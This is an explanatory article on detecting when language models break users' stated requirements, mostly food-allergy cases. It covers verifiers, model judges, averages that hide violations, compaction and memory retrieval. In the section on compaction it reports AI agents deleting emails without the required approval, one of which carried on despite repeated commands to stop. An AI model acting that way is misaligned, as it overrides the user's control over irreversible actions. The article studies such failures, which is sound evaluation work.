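# Detecting when a language model breaks a user's stated requirements

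## What counts as breaking a stated requirement

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, writes text by predicting, one fragment at a time, what is likely to come next. People often attach conditions to their requests, such as "no nuts", "nothing over £50" or "don't send that email until I've read it". Sometimes the output breaks a condition, and it usually reads as fluently as output that meets it. Detecting these cases means checking outputs against what the user asked for, which requires first deciding what counts as a break.

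One of the early tests used food allergies. In *The credibility of dietary advice formulated by ChatGPT*, Niszczota and Rybicka (2023) had the chatbot write 56 diets for imaginary people with allergies. The requests covered 14 allergens and had four levels, from a plain request to diets that had to avoid two allergens or stay low in calories. A dietitian then checked the results. Safety meant only that the menu left out the food it was supposed to leave out. Four of the 56 diets (7.1%) failed to do so, Paweł Niszczota told Fox News Digital in an interview that Mammoth Times reprinted. ChatGPT had put almond milk into nut-free diets.

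Sosa-Holwerda, Park and colleagues (2024) also report four unsafe items in *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Nutrition Research*, though they call the 56 items meals. Medical Xpress (2023) reported only one unsafe plan, but the lead author's own figure is more trustworthy.

That figure is dated, however. The researchers entered their prompts on 28 January 2023, and OpenAI has replaced the underlying model many times since. Even for the version they tested, 56 diets are too few to estimate the rate precisely. How the model failed is still more useful than the rate. The menus mostly followed dietary guidelines, favoured fish and poultry over red meat, and included sensible tips such as reading labels carefully, so someone grading them for general quality would have rated them fairly well.

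### The vocabulary

A *constraint* is a condition the user has stated that the output must meet, such as "nothing with nuts in it". It is *hard* if any breach makes the output unacceptable. For a user with a nut allergy, the nut constraint is hard, because almond milk on one day makes a week's menu unacceptable even if the other six days are safe. "I'd rather not have fish twice in a week" is *soft*, because a menu with two fish dinners is worse but still usable. The wording alone may not show whether a constraint is hard or soft. "No dairy" is soft from someone who dislikes cheese and hard from someone with a milk allergy, so whoever builds a detector has to find out which it is or assume it is hard.

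A *violation* is an output or action that fails a stated constraint, whatever its other merits. The definition includes actions because some systems do more than write. If a user mentions a nut allergy and an assistant adds almond milk to their online shopping basket, the assistant has committed a violation even if its message to the user is faultless. Detecting this would require the *trace*, the full record of the session: the message that mentioned the allergy, the recipe page the system retrieved, the call to the shop's software and the final answer.

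Either code or another model can check the output. A *verifier* is a program that uses fixed rules to decide whether an output meets a constraint, for instance by comparing every ingredient with a list of tree nuts. A *model judge* is a language model that reads the output and makes the same sort of decision. *PA-CoT* (2026), a system for personalised nutrition advice, ends with a model judge. The judge is instructed to flag clear dangers, such as an allergen for a patient at risk of anaphylaxis (a severe, whole-body allergic reaction), and not to flag advice that is merely generic.

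A *slice* is a subset of cases with something in common. The requests that stated a nut allergy form a slice of the 56-diet study, and according to Niszczota, all four failures were in that slice. Accuracy can differ a lot between slices. In *OmniFood-Bench* (2026), which tests dietary advice from models that read images as well as text, Google's Gemini 3 Flash gave the right recommendation 41% of the time for patients with high blood lipids and 27% of the time for patients with diabetes. There were three possible answers, so guessing would have scored about 33%.

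An *aggregate metric* is one number that summarises many outputs, users, constraints or qualities. Averages of this kind can hide violations. Liu, Tao and Tu (2026) built a composite risk score for diets recommended by chatbots in *Auditing Nutritional and Behavioral Risk in Large Language Model–Generated Dietary Recommendations*. They acknowledge that nobody has validated the score against dietitians' judgment, that it relies on nutrient totals declared by the models themselves, and that it leaves out vitamins and minerals. They recommend it for screening only.

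### Violations, falsehoods and poor advice

Suppose a user asks for a nut-free day of meals. The answer includes porridge made with almond milk, a claim that almond milk is safe for people with nut allergies because processing removes the protein, and a total of 900 kcal for the day. The porridge breaks the user's requirement. The claim about processing is a *hallucination*, a plausible statement by a model that is false or unsupported by its sources. The 900 kcal total is poor advice for almost any adult, but it doesn't break a stated requirement because the user never mentioned calories.

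Each fault can occur without the others. If the remark about processing were deleted, the answer would contain no false statements, but the porridge would still break the constraint. *Med-Diet*, an evaluation of a nutrition system for chronic disease, gives real examples of two of the faults. GPT-4o suggested kelp soup, which is rich in iodine, for patients with an overactive thyroid. *Med-Diet* describes the soup as a real dish that went against clinical guidelines. It also reports that GLM-Z1-32B made up dietary principles.

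A factual error can also lead to a violation. The British Dietetic Association's *Can AI help you decide what to have for your dinner* describes a chatbot that confused dairy allergy with lactose intolerance, which is the lack of an enzyme that digests milk sugar. If the next menu then offers lactose-free cow's milk to someone allergic to milk protein, it violates that person's requirement.

Violations, false statements and poor advice are worth separating because they call for different evidence. To find a violation, a checker compares the output with the user's own words and a few facts about ingredients. To find a false statement, it needs outside sources and separate methods. It can judge advice as poor only against a standard that someone else supplies, and the 2026 adolescent diet study shows how much a constraint check can miss without one.

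*Artificial intelligence diet plans underestimate nutrient intake compared to dietitians in adolescents* (Bilen, Kalkan and Yılmaz Önal, 2026) compares chatbot diet plans with a dietitian's menus for four fictional 15-year-olds, an overweight boy and girl and an obese boy and girl. The researchers asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Bing Chat and Perplexity for a three-day weight-loss plan for each teenager, which produced 60 days of menus. The prompts were in Turkish and imitated a teenager's writing. They gave age, height, weight and sex, and asked for three meals and two snacks, with portions in grams or millilitres and foods that are easy to find in Turkey. They set no calorie target. The dietitian wrote a one-day reference menu for each teenager, and the researchers analysed all the menus with nutrition software.

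The chatbots' menus averaged 695 kcal a day less than the dietitian's (standard deviation 388). Carbohydrate supplied 32 to 36% of the energy in the chatbots' menus, below the recommended 45 to 65%. The dietitian had already cut about 500 kcal a day from the obese teenagers' menus for weight loss, so the chatbots' shortfall came on top of that cut.

A menu could meet every condition in those prompts and still be 695 kcal short. A verifier working from the prompt would pass it. If the teenager had written "2,200 kcal a day", the same menu might well have been a violation. Stating a target does not reliably prevent calorie errors, though. Bilen and colleagues cite one study in which it reduced them, but they also cite Niszczota and Rybicka for cases in which ChatGPT was given a clear target and missed it.

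The size of the gap is somewhat uncertain because it is based on one dietitian's menus, one per teenager, and on chatbot versions that their makers have since replaced. The direction of the gap seems more reliable, since *An Analysis of the Nutritional Value of Diets*, published in July 2026, also found chatbot meal plans too low in energy.

### Hard cases

Advice that conflicts with a requirement the user hasn't mentioned doesn't count as a violation. CNA's *Should you take nutrition advice from a chatbot?*, a reprint of a New York Times report, describes Alex Rawdin, a financial adviser in Philadelphia who started a ketogenic diet on a chatbot's advice. Several weeks in, he remembered that he had kidney stones and that his doctor had told him to limit animal protein. When he told the chatbot, it advised him to stop the diet. The original recommendation was poor advice, and Rawdin reasonably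 wished the chatbot had asked about his medical history. But it didn't break a stated requirement, because he hadn't yet mentioned the restriction. If the chatbot had suggested a steak dinner after he mentioned it, that would have been a violation.

A requirement the user stated earlier still applies if the system has a record of it, and the user shouldn't have to repeat it in the latest message. In a sample dialogue from *DyadMem* (2026), a benchmark of long-term memory, the user opens by asking for a quick decision about a conference dinner at a fish restaurant. That message doesn't mention the user's seafood allergy, which appears elsewhere in the dialogue.

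Some requirements are so ordinary that nobody thinks to state them. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) reproduces the instructions for a model judge that receives a safety fact with each answer, for example that children under 24 months should not eat whole macadamia nuts. An evaluator is right to test for this, but the rule comes from the evaluator, so failures to meet it belong in a separate count from failures to do what users asked.

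Whether a response breaks a requirement can also depend on how the requirement is worded. In *Using a Large Language Model Chatbot for Allergen Avoidance Counseling*, Phadungsaksawasdi, Kamolphasukchuen and Tresukosol (2026) asked GPT-4 between September 2023 and January 2024 for products suitable for people with skin allergies. They used 450 prompts covering 30 allergens and requested five products per prompt, or 2,250 in total. Forty products contained the allergen. Another 45 did not, but contained something that cross-reacts with it, meaning that it can set off the same allergy. A cross-reacting product meets the requirement in one version of the prompt, which asked for brands that "do not contain" the allergen, but not in another, which asked for brands that patients with the allergy can use. The researchers counted cross-reactions separately, which seems right because it lets readers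 apply either standard.

Users also change their minds. If a user says in March that she is vegetarian and in June that she eats fish again, she has changed the constraint, so a salmon recipe in July doesn't break it. A workable rule is that a constraint holds from when the user states it until she changes or withdraws it. To apply this rule, a detector has to read the whole trace in order. It would wrongly flag the salmon recipe if it read only the March message, and reading only the July message would make it miss earlier constraints that still apply.

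A system's inference that a requirement no longer applies doesn't count as the user withdrawing it. *MemEvoBench* (2026), which tests how stored memories mislead AI agents, includes scenarios where an agent keeps applying outdated food advice, and others where it treats the absence of past allergy complaints as proof that a dish is safe, even though someone who has gone a month without a reaction can still be allergic. If the user's own words are ambiguous ("I think I've grown out of it"), it is sensible to keep a hard constraint and ask.

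Two stated constraints may conflict, though often less than it seems. The same Times report describes Julie Bernstein, 76 and a vegan for decades, whose doctor wanted her to eat more protein and recommended chicken and steak. ChatGPT produced menus built on lentils, quinoa, protein powder and chia seeds, which satisfied both constraints. When no output can satisfy both, a hard constraint should take priority over a soft one. If both are hard, the only acceptable response is to tell the user they conflict and ask which to relax. Dropping either one without telling the user counts as a violation.

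A user's request can also conflict with the user's interests. Sosa-Holwerda and colleagues recount that Niszczota and Rybicka asked ChatGPT for low-energy diets to see whether it would object, and it gave no warning. Supplying the diets broke no stated requirement, since the user had asked for them, but omitting the warning was poor advice.

The last case is a refusal, which cannot include a forbidden item. The judge instructions in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* count a refusal as a pass. This is reasonable when testing whether a model causes harm, but it makes little sense when testing whether the model helps, since a model that refused everything would get full marks. The skin-allergy study handled refusals better. For 188 of the 2,250 expected products, GPT-4 named nothing and gave only general tips, such as checking labels. Phadungsaksawasdi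 and colleagues recorded these as "unresponsive", separate from valid and invalid answers, and then entered the same questions once more. This reduced the unresponsive cases to 49 and added 89 valid products, 46 whose ingredients they could not establish, three cross-reactions and one that contained the allergen. The second attempt therefore produced a valid product for nearly half of the original refusals, which a score that counted refusals as safe would have concealed.

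### Why a confident tone gives no warning

A *confident error* is a violation or a false statement presented without any sign of doubt. When a waiter hesitates over whether the sauce contains nuts, the customer can take it as a warning, because waiters hesitate more when they don't know. A chatbot's tone is a poor warning because it hardly varies with the chance of error. *Large language models in clinical nutrition* (Belkhouribchia and Pen, 2025) attributes this to the way models produce text from probabilistic patterns, which can make a wrong answer as plausible as a right one.

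Bayes' rule gives P(V | C) = P(V) × P(C | V) / P(C), where V is a violation and C is a confident tone. If confident wording is as common among violations as among outputs in general, then P(C | V) = P(C), so P(V | C) = P(V), and a confident tone doesn't help the user judge whether the output breaks a requirement. In the 2023 study, the chance that a diet contained the allergen would then have stayed at about 7% however confident the wording was.

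Nick Tiller, who researches health misinformation at the Lundquist Institute in California, told the Times that chatbots "always respond confidently and authoritatively". CNA reports that in February 2025 he and his colleagues put health questions to five chatbots, and raters judged 72% of the 50 nutrition answers ineffective or harmful if followed. Tiller expects newer models to do better, but doubts that all the problems are gone. *OmniFood-Bench* found that models in 2026 still gave polite, benign-sounding advice about foods that were dangerous for the patient.

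Asking a model the same question more than once can reveal an error that its tone hides. McGill University's *Artificial intelligence shows promise as an educational tool for parents* describes a test in which ChatGPT was asked whether oral immunotherapy, a treatment that feeds a child small amounts of the allergen, can make the allergy worse. One reply was yes and another was no. A parent who asked only once would not have seen the other answer.

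Like tone, a disclaimer can't help anyone tell safe menus from unsafe ones if it appears on both. Most of the low-calorie menus in the 56-diet study carried a general line about supervision by a health professional but no warning about the calorie restriction itself.

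## How average scores hide violations

Someone reading a single menu can judge it only by its wording, and confident wording doesn't show that the menu meets the user's requirements. A developer with thousands of menus can check them all but must then summarize the results for a team, usually as an average. An average lets successes offset failures, which a hard constraint does not allow.

Developers average scores across the constraints in a request, the users who send requests, and the qualities of an answer. Each of these averages can hide violations.

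### Averaging over constraints

Suppose a test produces m outputs and each has to meet k constraints. Let sᵢⱼ be 1 if output i meets constraint j, and 0 if it doesn't. The *per-constraint pass rate* is the share of all the individual checks that pass:

per-constraint pass rate = (1 / mk) × Σᵢ Σⱼ sᵢⱼ

The *all-pass rate* is the share of outputs that meet every one of their constraints:

all-pass rate = (1 / m) × Σᵢ Πⱼ sᵢⱼ

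The Π multiplies together the k values for each output, so a single 0 makes the whole output count as a failure.

Suppose a user asks for a weekly menu with eight constraints, such as no nuts, no meat, a £50 budget and a limit on cooking time. If a model meets each constraint 95% of the time, and breaking one doesn't change the chance of breaking another, the chance that it meets all eight is 0.95⁸, or about 66%. About a third of users would get a menu that breaks at least one constraint, but a developer who looks only at the per-constraint rate would see 95%.

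Failures may not be independent, in which case the all-pass rate depends on how they are spread across menus. Suppose 40 of the 800 checks on a hundred of these menus fail. If each failure is in a different menu, the all-pass rate is 60%. If five menus break all eight constraints and the rest are perfect, it is 95%. With k constraints per menu and a per-constraint rate of p, the all-pass rate can be anywhere from 1 − k(1 − p), or zero if that is negative, up to p. Calculating it therefore requires the results of the individual checks.

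*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) measures both rates as the number of constraints grows. Its test, Constraint Saturation Evaluation, gives a model a topic and between one and twelve constraints from a pool of 36 types. One example asks for a short essay on renewable energy that avoids the letter "e", has exactly three paragraphs, uses no word longer than eight letters and includes the words "solar", "carbon" and "wind". Vasileva ran 4,527 prompts on 15 models and used a verifier to check every constraint, for a total of 369,753 checks. The pass rates exclude about 56,000 of these checks, which were on prompts she had deliberately made impossible.

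With one constraint, the models passed 70.7% of the time. With eight, they met about 41% of the individual constraints, but only 5.7% of outputs met all eight. The per-constraint rate fell to about 92% of its previous value with each added constraint, and a curve fitted to prompts with one to eight constraints predicted the rates at nine to twelve to within 0.2 percentage points on average. The share of outputs that met every constraint was below 4% at nine constraints and 1.4% at twelve. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the best of the 15 models, met every constraint at least half the time with up to six constraints. For 12 of the models, the share of outputs meeting every constraint fell below half with three or fewer.

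Vasileva describes the failures as nearly independent, but 0.41⁸ is about 0.08%, roughly a seventieth of 5.7%. Much of the gap arises because 41% is an average over very unequal models. At eight constraints, their rates ranged from 12% (DeepSeek V4 Pro) to 80% (GPT-5.5), and the average of the rates' eighth powers is larger than the eighth power of their average. Raising each model's rate to the eighth power before averaging gives about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 alone accounts for three quarters of that.

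Constraints of unequal difficulty can have the same effect if easy ones tend to appear together. Suppose each prompt has eight constraints, and a model meets each constraint 90% of the time in half the prompts and 10% of the time in the other half. The per-constraint rate is 50%, which would predict an all-pass rate of 0.5⁸, or 0.4%. The true rate is about 21.5%, because nearly all the successes come from the easy prompts. Mixing easy and hard constraints at random would remove the effect. But Vasileva's software rejects about 82% of eight-constraint combinations because no text could satisfy them, so the remaining mixtures are not random, which probably explains some of the gap.

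The rest probably comes from failures that cluster within a response. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro refused about half of the satisfiable prompts they failed, and a refusal breaks several constraints at once. An essay with the wrong number of sentences also fails every other constraint that depends on the count. Across 601 pairs of constraints, the correlation between failures averaged only 0.067 (0 means unrelated, 1 means they always fail together). It was 0.50 between writing a set number of sentences and making their first letters spell a word. Vasileva estimates that the rate of passing all eight constraints in a prompt is about four points higher than it would be if failures were independent. That estimate is rough, since the same method gives a 26-point difference for a single constraint, where the actual and predicted rates are identical by definition.

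The choice of metric changes which model looks better. These are six of the 15, with results pooled over prompts of every length:

| Model | Per-constraint pass rate (rank) | All-pass rate (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 79.8% (1st) | 64.2% (1st) |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 56.6% (3rd) | 24.1% (5th) |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 55.6% (4th) | 31.6% (4th) |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 46.4% (6th) | 12.4% (12th) |
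| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42.1% (11th) | 39.4% (3rd) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 35.6% (12th) | 23.2% (6th) |

The largest shift, by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, is the least trustworthy. The prompts told models to put the final answer between two markers, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so only 47% of the time. When it didn't, the verifiers read its working as well as its answer, which tended to make it fail many constraints at once. The comparison between Google's smaller Flash-Lite and Anthropic's Claude 4.6 Opus is more reliable because both used the markers at least 90% of the time. Flash-Lite is one point ahead on the per-constraint rate but 7.5 points behind on the all-pass rate, the share of outputs that meet every constraint. A team that chose by the per-constraint rate would therefore pick the model that more often breaks at least one requirement. Because the per-constraint rate pools constraints across prompts,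 it also gives a prompt with twelve constraints twelve times the weight of a prompt with one, while the all-pass rate weights them equally. Comparing models at a fixed number of constraints avoids this distortion.

These percentages don't carry over to meal planning. The test uses constraints few people would ask for, such as sentences whose lengths form a palindrome, and Vasileva calls twelve constraints a stress test because real systems usually combine two to six. She also left out every constraint that takes judgment to check, such as tone or factual accuracy, and developers have since released stronger models. The arithmetic, however, applies to any request with several constraints. Vasileva cites some evidence from a less artificial setting: in CCTU, a 2026 benchmark of models using software tools under constraints, no model completed more than 20% of tasks when every constraint had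 to hold.

Of the constraints tested, a ban on one particular word is the most like a food allergy. When given eight or more constraints, models still obeyed this ban in 87% of checks but hit an exact number of characters in only 4.5%, so an average of about 41% is far from both rates. Even the 87% may overstate how reliably a model would plan nut-free meals, because avoiding the word "almond" is easier than avoiding almonds, which are also in marzipan and frangipane.

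The all-pass rate isn't enough for a user with an allergy either, because a menu that runs £1 over a soft budget fails it just as a menu with nuts does. It also magnifies a detector's mistakes. If a verifier wrongly reports a violation in 1% of its checks on compliant output, a model that never breaks a constraint will appear to satisfy all eight only 92% of the time (0.99⁸). A hard constraint therefore needs its own pass rate.

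Partial credit hides even more violations. Vasileva also gave each constraint a continuous score, so that a 48-word essay gets about 0.96 when the target is 50 words. The models' average score was 78.6% on the rule that no word may appear twice, but they strictly satisfied it only 28.4% of the time. Partial credit is reasonable for a word count, but a week's meal plan for someone with a nut allergy would score 95% if one of its 21 meals contained nuts.

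Losses on each constraint multiply, so a small gain on each one raises the all-pass rate considerably. If failures are independent, a model has to meet each of the eight constraints 99.4% of the time to satisfy all of them in 95% of outputs. Vasileva found that telling models to plan before writing didn't help consistently. Having them check and revise their own output raised the all-pass rate by 11.5 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 3.7 for GPT-5.5, but not at all for Claude 4.7 Opus. Repeated attempts helped less than independent attempts would have.

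### Averaging over users

A score can also improve while the people with the most at stake get worse service. Suppose 1,000 people each send one request, and 40 of them state an allergy. A developer runs the same requests through two versions of a system and counts the outputs that break a stated requirement:

| Slice | Requests | Version A violations | Version B violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| States an allergy | 40 | 10 (25%) | 16 (40%) |
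| States no allergy | 960 | 10 (1.0%) | 2 (0.2%) |
| All | 1,000 | 20 (2.0%) | 18 (1.8%) |

Version A passes 98.0% of requests and version B passes 98.2%. A team that releases whichever version scores higher would release B, and violations among users with allergies would rise from 25% to 40%.

The overall violation rate is a weighted sum of the rates in the slices:

V = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …

Here w is a slice's share of the requests and v is its violation rate. For version A, the formula gives 0.04 × 25% + 0.96 × 1.04% = 2.0%. Because the allergy slice has only 4% of the weight, its violation rate can rise by 24 percentage points without changing the average if the rate among everyone else falls by one point. A system that violated every allergy request and no others would still pass on 96% of requests.

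With only 40 allergy requests, the difference between 10 violations and 16 could be due to chance. The developer can write more of these requests for the test, so that they make up a larger share than in real use. With 400, a difference between 100 violations and 160 would be very hard to attribute to chance. The developer can still calculate the overall score by giving allergy requests their real weight of 4%.

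The problem is older than chatbots. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2020), Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues studied programs that read medical images. They used *hidden stratification* to mean that a category contains unlabelled subgroups and a program does badly on some of them. In one example, a program detected collapsed lungs on chest X-rays much better in patients who already had a chest drain, the treatment, than in patients who didn't. The overall score hid the program's weaker performance on patients without a drain, who most needed a diagnosis.

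Slices based on stated constraints are easier to find, because the user has put the constraint into words and a developer can search for it. The developer still has to do that search, because an average score doesn't show which slice the failures are in. In the 2023 study of 56 diets, the overall pass rate was about 93%, which didn't show that every failure was in the nut-free slice.

A more recent recipe study shows both the value of slices and how easily they mislead. Mohbat and Zaki (2025), in *KERL*, describe a recommender that answers questions such as which low-protein recipes use baking soda and tomato paste, leave out rice flour and stay under a cholesterol limit. It looks up recipes with the right dietary tag in a database of about a million, and a small language model then picks out the ones that meet the other conditions. The main measure is F1, which combines precision (P, the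 share of recommended recipes that were correct) with recall (R, the share of correct recipes that the system found):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Mohbat and Zaki report an F1 of 0.973 overall, 0.873 for gluten-free questions and 0.667 for dairy-free ones. The test set has 7,790 questions, including 187 gluten-free questions and three dairy-free ones. If the system had got all three dairy-free questions wrong, the overall score would hardly have changed.

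The dairy-free score of 0.667 comes from three questions, which are too few to test a system properly. The gluten-free score rests on more data, but the paper gives it as 0.873 in the main table and 0.966 in an appendix. All four numbers in that appendix row match the main table's row for egg-free recipes, so somebody probably copied the wrong row.

Neither figure means that the system recommended food containing dairy or gluten. Every recipe it chose from already carried the dietary tag, so its mistakes concerned the other conditions. For gluten-free questions, precision was 0.992 and recall 0.779, so most mistakes were suitable recipes the system left out, and it rarely recommended unsuitable ones. F1 weights both kinds of mistake equally, but for someone with coeliac disease, who has to avoid gluten, missing a suitable recipe is much less serious than being recommended an unsuitable one.

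Mohbat and Zaki attribute the weak dairy-free result to a shortage of training examples. Only seven recipes in their data had that tag, which yielded 18 training questions. If they are right, the scarcity that makes a model bad at a slice also keeps that slice from affecting the average, and this combination may be common.

Weighting the 15 dietary categories equally solves only part of the problem. Their average is 0.94, which still looks good. Three dairy-free questions also count as much as 1,407 low-sodium ones, so one lucky answer could shift the average noticeably. Reporting each allergy category separately, with its number of cases, is better.

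### Averaging over qualities

A recipe can have a high average score and still be dangerous. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Recipe Generation* (Vij, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to score recipes from 1 to 5 on six qualities: clarity, completeness, consistency, practicality, relevance and allergen safety. A recipe that scored 1 for allergen safety and 5 for everything else would average 4.33 out of 5.

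Vij and colleagues report the six scores separately instead of calculating that average, and their results show why this is sensible. When the prompt told models to replace allergens, the standard version of Microsoft's Phi-2 would have had the best average of the six systems, 2.64. But it scored 2.46 on allergen safety, while two versions of a smaller model, SmolLM, that the researchers had trained further on recipes scored 2.57 and 2.54. The differences are small and the researchers call their judge "quite stochastic", so they don't prove that SmolLM was safer, but someone who saw only the averages wouldn't know that it might be.

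Separate scores can still hide violations, because each is a mean over 500 recipes. Take the mean of 2.57 for allergen safety. If the judge gave only 1s and 5s, about 39% of the recipes were safe. If it gave only 2s and 3s, it may not have considered any of them fully safe. Counting the recipes that contain the allergen would show how many broke the requirement, and it doesn't need a five-point scale. In one example, the models had to adapt cottage cheese waffles for someone avoiding milk, eggs and fish. One version of SmolLM produced waffle cups with a creamy cottage cheese topping, and Phi-2's ingredients included ricotta and parmesan.

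If a developer keeps a single score, safety needs a large weight for unsafe recipes to rank below mediocre ones. Let w be the weight on safety, with the other qualities sharing the rest. An unsafe recipe with a 1 for safety and 5s for everything else scores 5(1 − w) + w, or 5 − 4w. It ranks below a mediocre recipe with 3s throughout only if w is more than one half, and below a recipe with 2s throughout only if w is more than three quarters. At that weight, the other qualities barely affect the score.

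A single low score lowers a geometric mean (the nth root of the product of n scores) more than it lowers an ordinary average, but not by enough here. Five 5s and a 1 have a geometric mean of 3.8, still above the mediocre recipe's 3.0. Taking the lowest of the six scores would catch the unsafe recipe, but it would rate a recipe that is merely badly written just as low.

What works is to take the hard constraint out of the score altogether. The developer first counts the outputs that violate it, and then averages the other qualities over the outputs that pass. Giving each violation a zero and averaging everything together doesn't achieve this, because better writing in the safe recipes could again make up for more unsafe ones. (Factual questions have their own version of the trade, since a score that counts only correct answers rewards guessing over admitting doubt.)

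An average lets a high score on one criterion make up for a low score on another, which is fine when users would accept the trade. Someone who mildly prefers quick recipes may be happy to spend ten more minutes on a much better dinner, and an average can represent that. But a user with a nut allergy would not accept nuts in return for clearer instructions, and no weight in the average describes that preference well.

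### When an average is good enough

The main advantage of averages is that they are stable. In the example with 1,000 requests, version A's pass rate of 98.0% has a margin of error of about 0.9 percentage points at the usual 95% confidence level, while its 25% violation rate in the allergy slice has a margin of about 13 points. A team that drew 40 new allergy requests every week would see that rate vary widely even if nobody changed the system, and could waste a lot of time trying to explain noise.

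The per-constraint rate also has smaller error bars than the all-pass rate, but this does not necessarily make it better at detecting an improvement. With 100 outputs, eight independent constraints and 95% reliability on each, the standard error (the typical size of a chance fluctuation) is about 0.8 points for the per-constraint rate and 4.7 for the all-pass rate. If reliability rises to 96%, the per-constraint rate rises by one point and the all-pass rate by almost six. Both changes are a little over one standard error, so the two rates are about equally good at detecting this improvement.

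The per-constraint rate is more useful than the all-pass rate when almost every output fails at least one constraint. At twelve constraints, the models in Vasileva's study had an average all-pass rate of 1.4%, too low to tell most of them apart, but their per-constraint rates ranged from about 12% to 53%. A developer working on such a hard task needs to see progress long before complete outputs start to pass.

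An average over users is a fair guide to which system is better when the same system scores best in every slice. The language model inside KERL scored 0.41 before its special training and 0.973 after it, and Mohbat and Zaki report that the trained system beat the alternatives in every dietary category they compared. The overall score and the slices would therefore have led to the same choice. The slices disagree in the example of versions A and B, and an evaluator can only tell the two situations apart by looking at the slices.

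Average scores are also only comparable over time if the mix of users stays the same. If the share of requests that state an allergy doubled from 4% to 8%, version A's pass rate would drop from 98.0% to about 97.0% without any change to the system. A developer could easily mistake the drop for a fault in the latest release.

A reasonable release rule first limits how often a version may violate each hard constraint, then uses the average score only to choose among the versions that stay within every limit. If the limit for allergy violations were 1%, versions A and B would both fail, and the 0.2-point difference between them would not affect the decision.

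## Why a model breaks a constraint it can repeat

A developer can use a limit on allergy violations to decide when to hold back a release, but not to work out what to repair. Suppose a user tells an assistant in March that she is allergic to tree nuts, and in May she asks it for a macaron recipe. The assistant gives her one that contains almond flour, but when she then asks what she is allergic to, it replies "tree nuts".

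A language model carries nothing over from one reply to the next. It writes each reply from the text that the surrounding software gives it, called the *context*. To avoid almond flour, the model needs the allergy to be in that text, has to connect the two, and has to give the allergy priority over the user's other requests. A failure at any of these steps produces the same recipe, so a developer can find out which one failed only by changing one thing and rerunning the request.

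### Summaries that omit the constraint

A context has a maximum length, so in a long session the software replaces older messages with a summary, a step developers call *compaction*. If the summary omits a rule such as "ask me before you delete anything", the model continues without it, and the user gets no warning.

Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, described this happening to her in a post that the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog. She had asked an agent (a system in which a language model operates other software) to suggest which emails to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and she wrote that the agent lost her instruction in the process. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* identifies the agent as OpenClaw and adds that it carried on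 despite repeated commands to stop. Compaction doesn't obviously explain why it carried on, because those commands, the last of which was "STOP OPENCLAW", were new messages.

*Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) describes an experiment in which an agent had a similar job. It had to clean up a mailbox and get the user's approval before deleting anything. When the session passed 100,000 tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write), the software compacted it, and the user then sent a short message such as "continue". Combining 20 runs with five versions of that message gave 100 sessions. The agent followed the rule before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions.

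The summary kept the rule in only 25 of the 100 sessions. Unapproved deletions occurred in two of those (8%) and in 28 of the other 75 (37%). The sessions are not fully independent, since each run supplied five of them, but a second comparison is better controlled. When the sessions were repeated from the same summaries and mailboxes, with the user restating the rule in the first message after compaction, the share with unapproved deletions fell from 30% to 13%. More than half of the original violations therefore happened because the rule was missing, but 13% of sessions had unapproved deletions even with the rule in the user's latest message.

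Compaction may matter less in ordinary programming work. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) tracks 269 user rules through coding sessions. Summaries omitted 48 of them, and half of those never came up again. Agents broke seven of the 24 that did (29%), compared with 26 of 137 rules that the summaries had kept (19%). The difference is about one standard error, and the paper does not claim that omitting a rule causes violations. Losing the inbox rule probably did more damage because the rule applied to almost everything the agent did next, and nothing in a mailbox indicates that deletion needs approval.

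A developer can search each summary for the user's constraints, which is worth doing because it takes little effort. But the search would not have caught the 26 violations of rules that were still in the summaries.

### Memories that never surface

Assistants that remember people across conversations usually keep notes about each user in a database. The notes eventually outgrow the context, so the software has to choose a few to include with each request. A common method converts every note and every request into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for texts on similar subjects, and picks the notes closest to the request. The process has two steps:

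M̂ = Retrieve(M, q)

a = LLM(q, M̂)

Here M is the full set of notes, q is the request, M̂ is the handful of notes that the search returns, and a is the model's answer. A note about a tree-nut allergy and a request for macarons have no subject in common, but they are connected by the fact that macarons contain almonds. The language model can supply that fact, but it runs only after the search has chosen the notes.

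*Keep It InMind* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) presents InMind, a benchmark for this problem. Each of its 125 tasks has a personal fact, a direct question about the fact, and an everyday request whose right answer depends on it. In one example, a cat owner asks whether lilies, many of which are poisonous to cats, would make a good centrepiece. Public sources, such as allergen guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, support the link between fact and request in 113 tasks, and experts wrote the other 12. The researchers planted each fact in a long series of conversations, ran 38 more sessions, and then put both the question and the request to six memory systems. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini wrote the answers.

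Three controls separate the possible causes of a wrong answer. Asking for the fact directly shows whether the system stored it. Putting the fact in the context shows whether the model can make the connection. A judge, without seeing the answer, checks whether the context produced by the search contains the fact.

| Measurement | Share of tasks |
|---|---|
| Six memory systems answer the direct question | 76.0–100.0% |
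| The fact reaches the context after the everyday request | 0.8–12.0% |
| The answer to that request applies the fact | 3.2–14.4% |
| The answer applies the fact when it is placed in the context | 84.0% |
| The answer applies the fact when a user profile is always in the context | 68.8% |

The ranges cover each system with two embeddings. Most systems had stored the fact and the model could usually make the connection, so most of the loss comes from the search. An embedding with eight times as many numbers brought the fact into the context more often for all six systems, but never in more than 12% of tasks. More searching didn't solve the problem either. One system, A-RAG, could take up to 15 steps per request and applied the fact in 4.8% or 7.2% of tasks, depending on the embedding. Li and colleagues explain that a search about lilies returns notes on similar topics. The useful search is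 "does the user keep a cat?", and a system would run it only if it had already inferred what lilies might harm.

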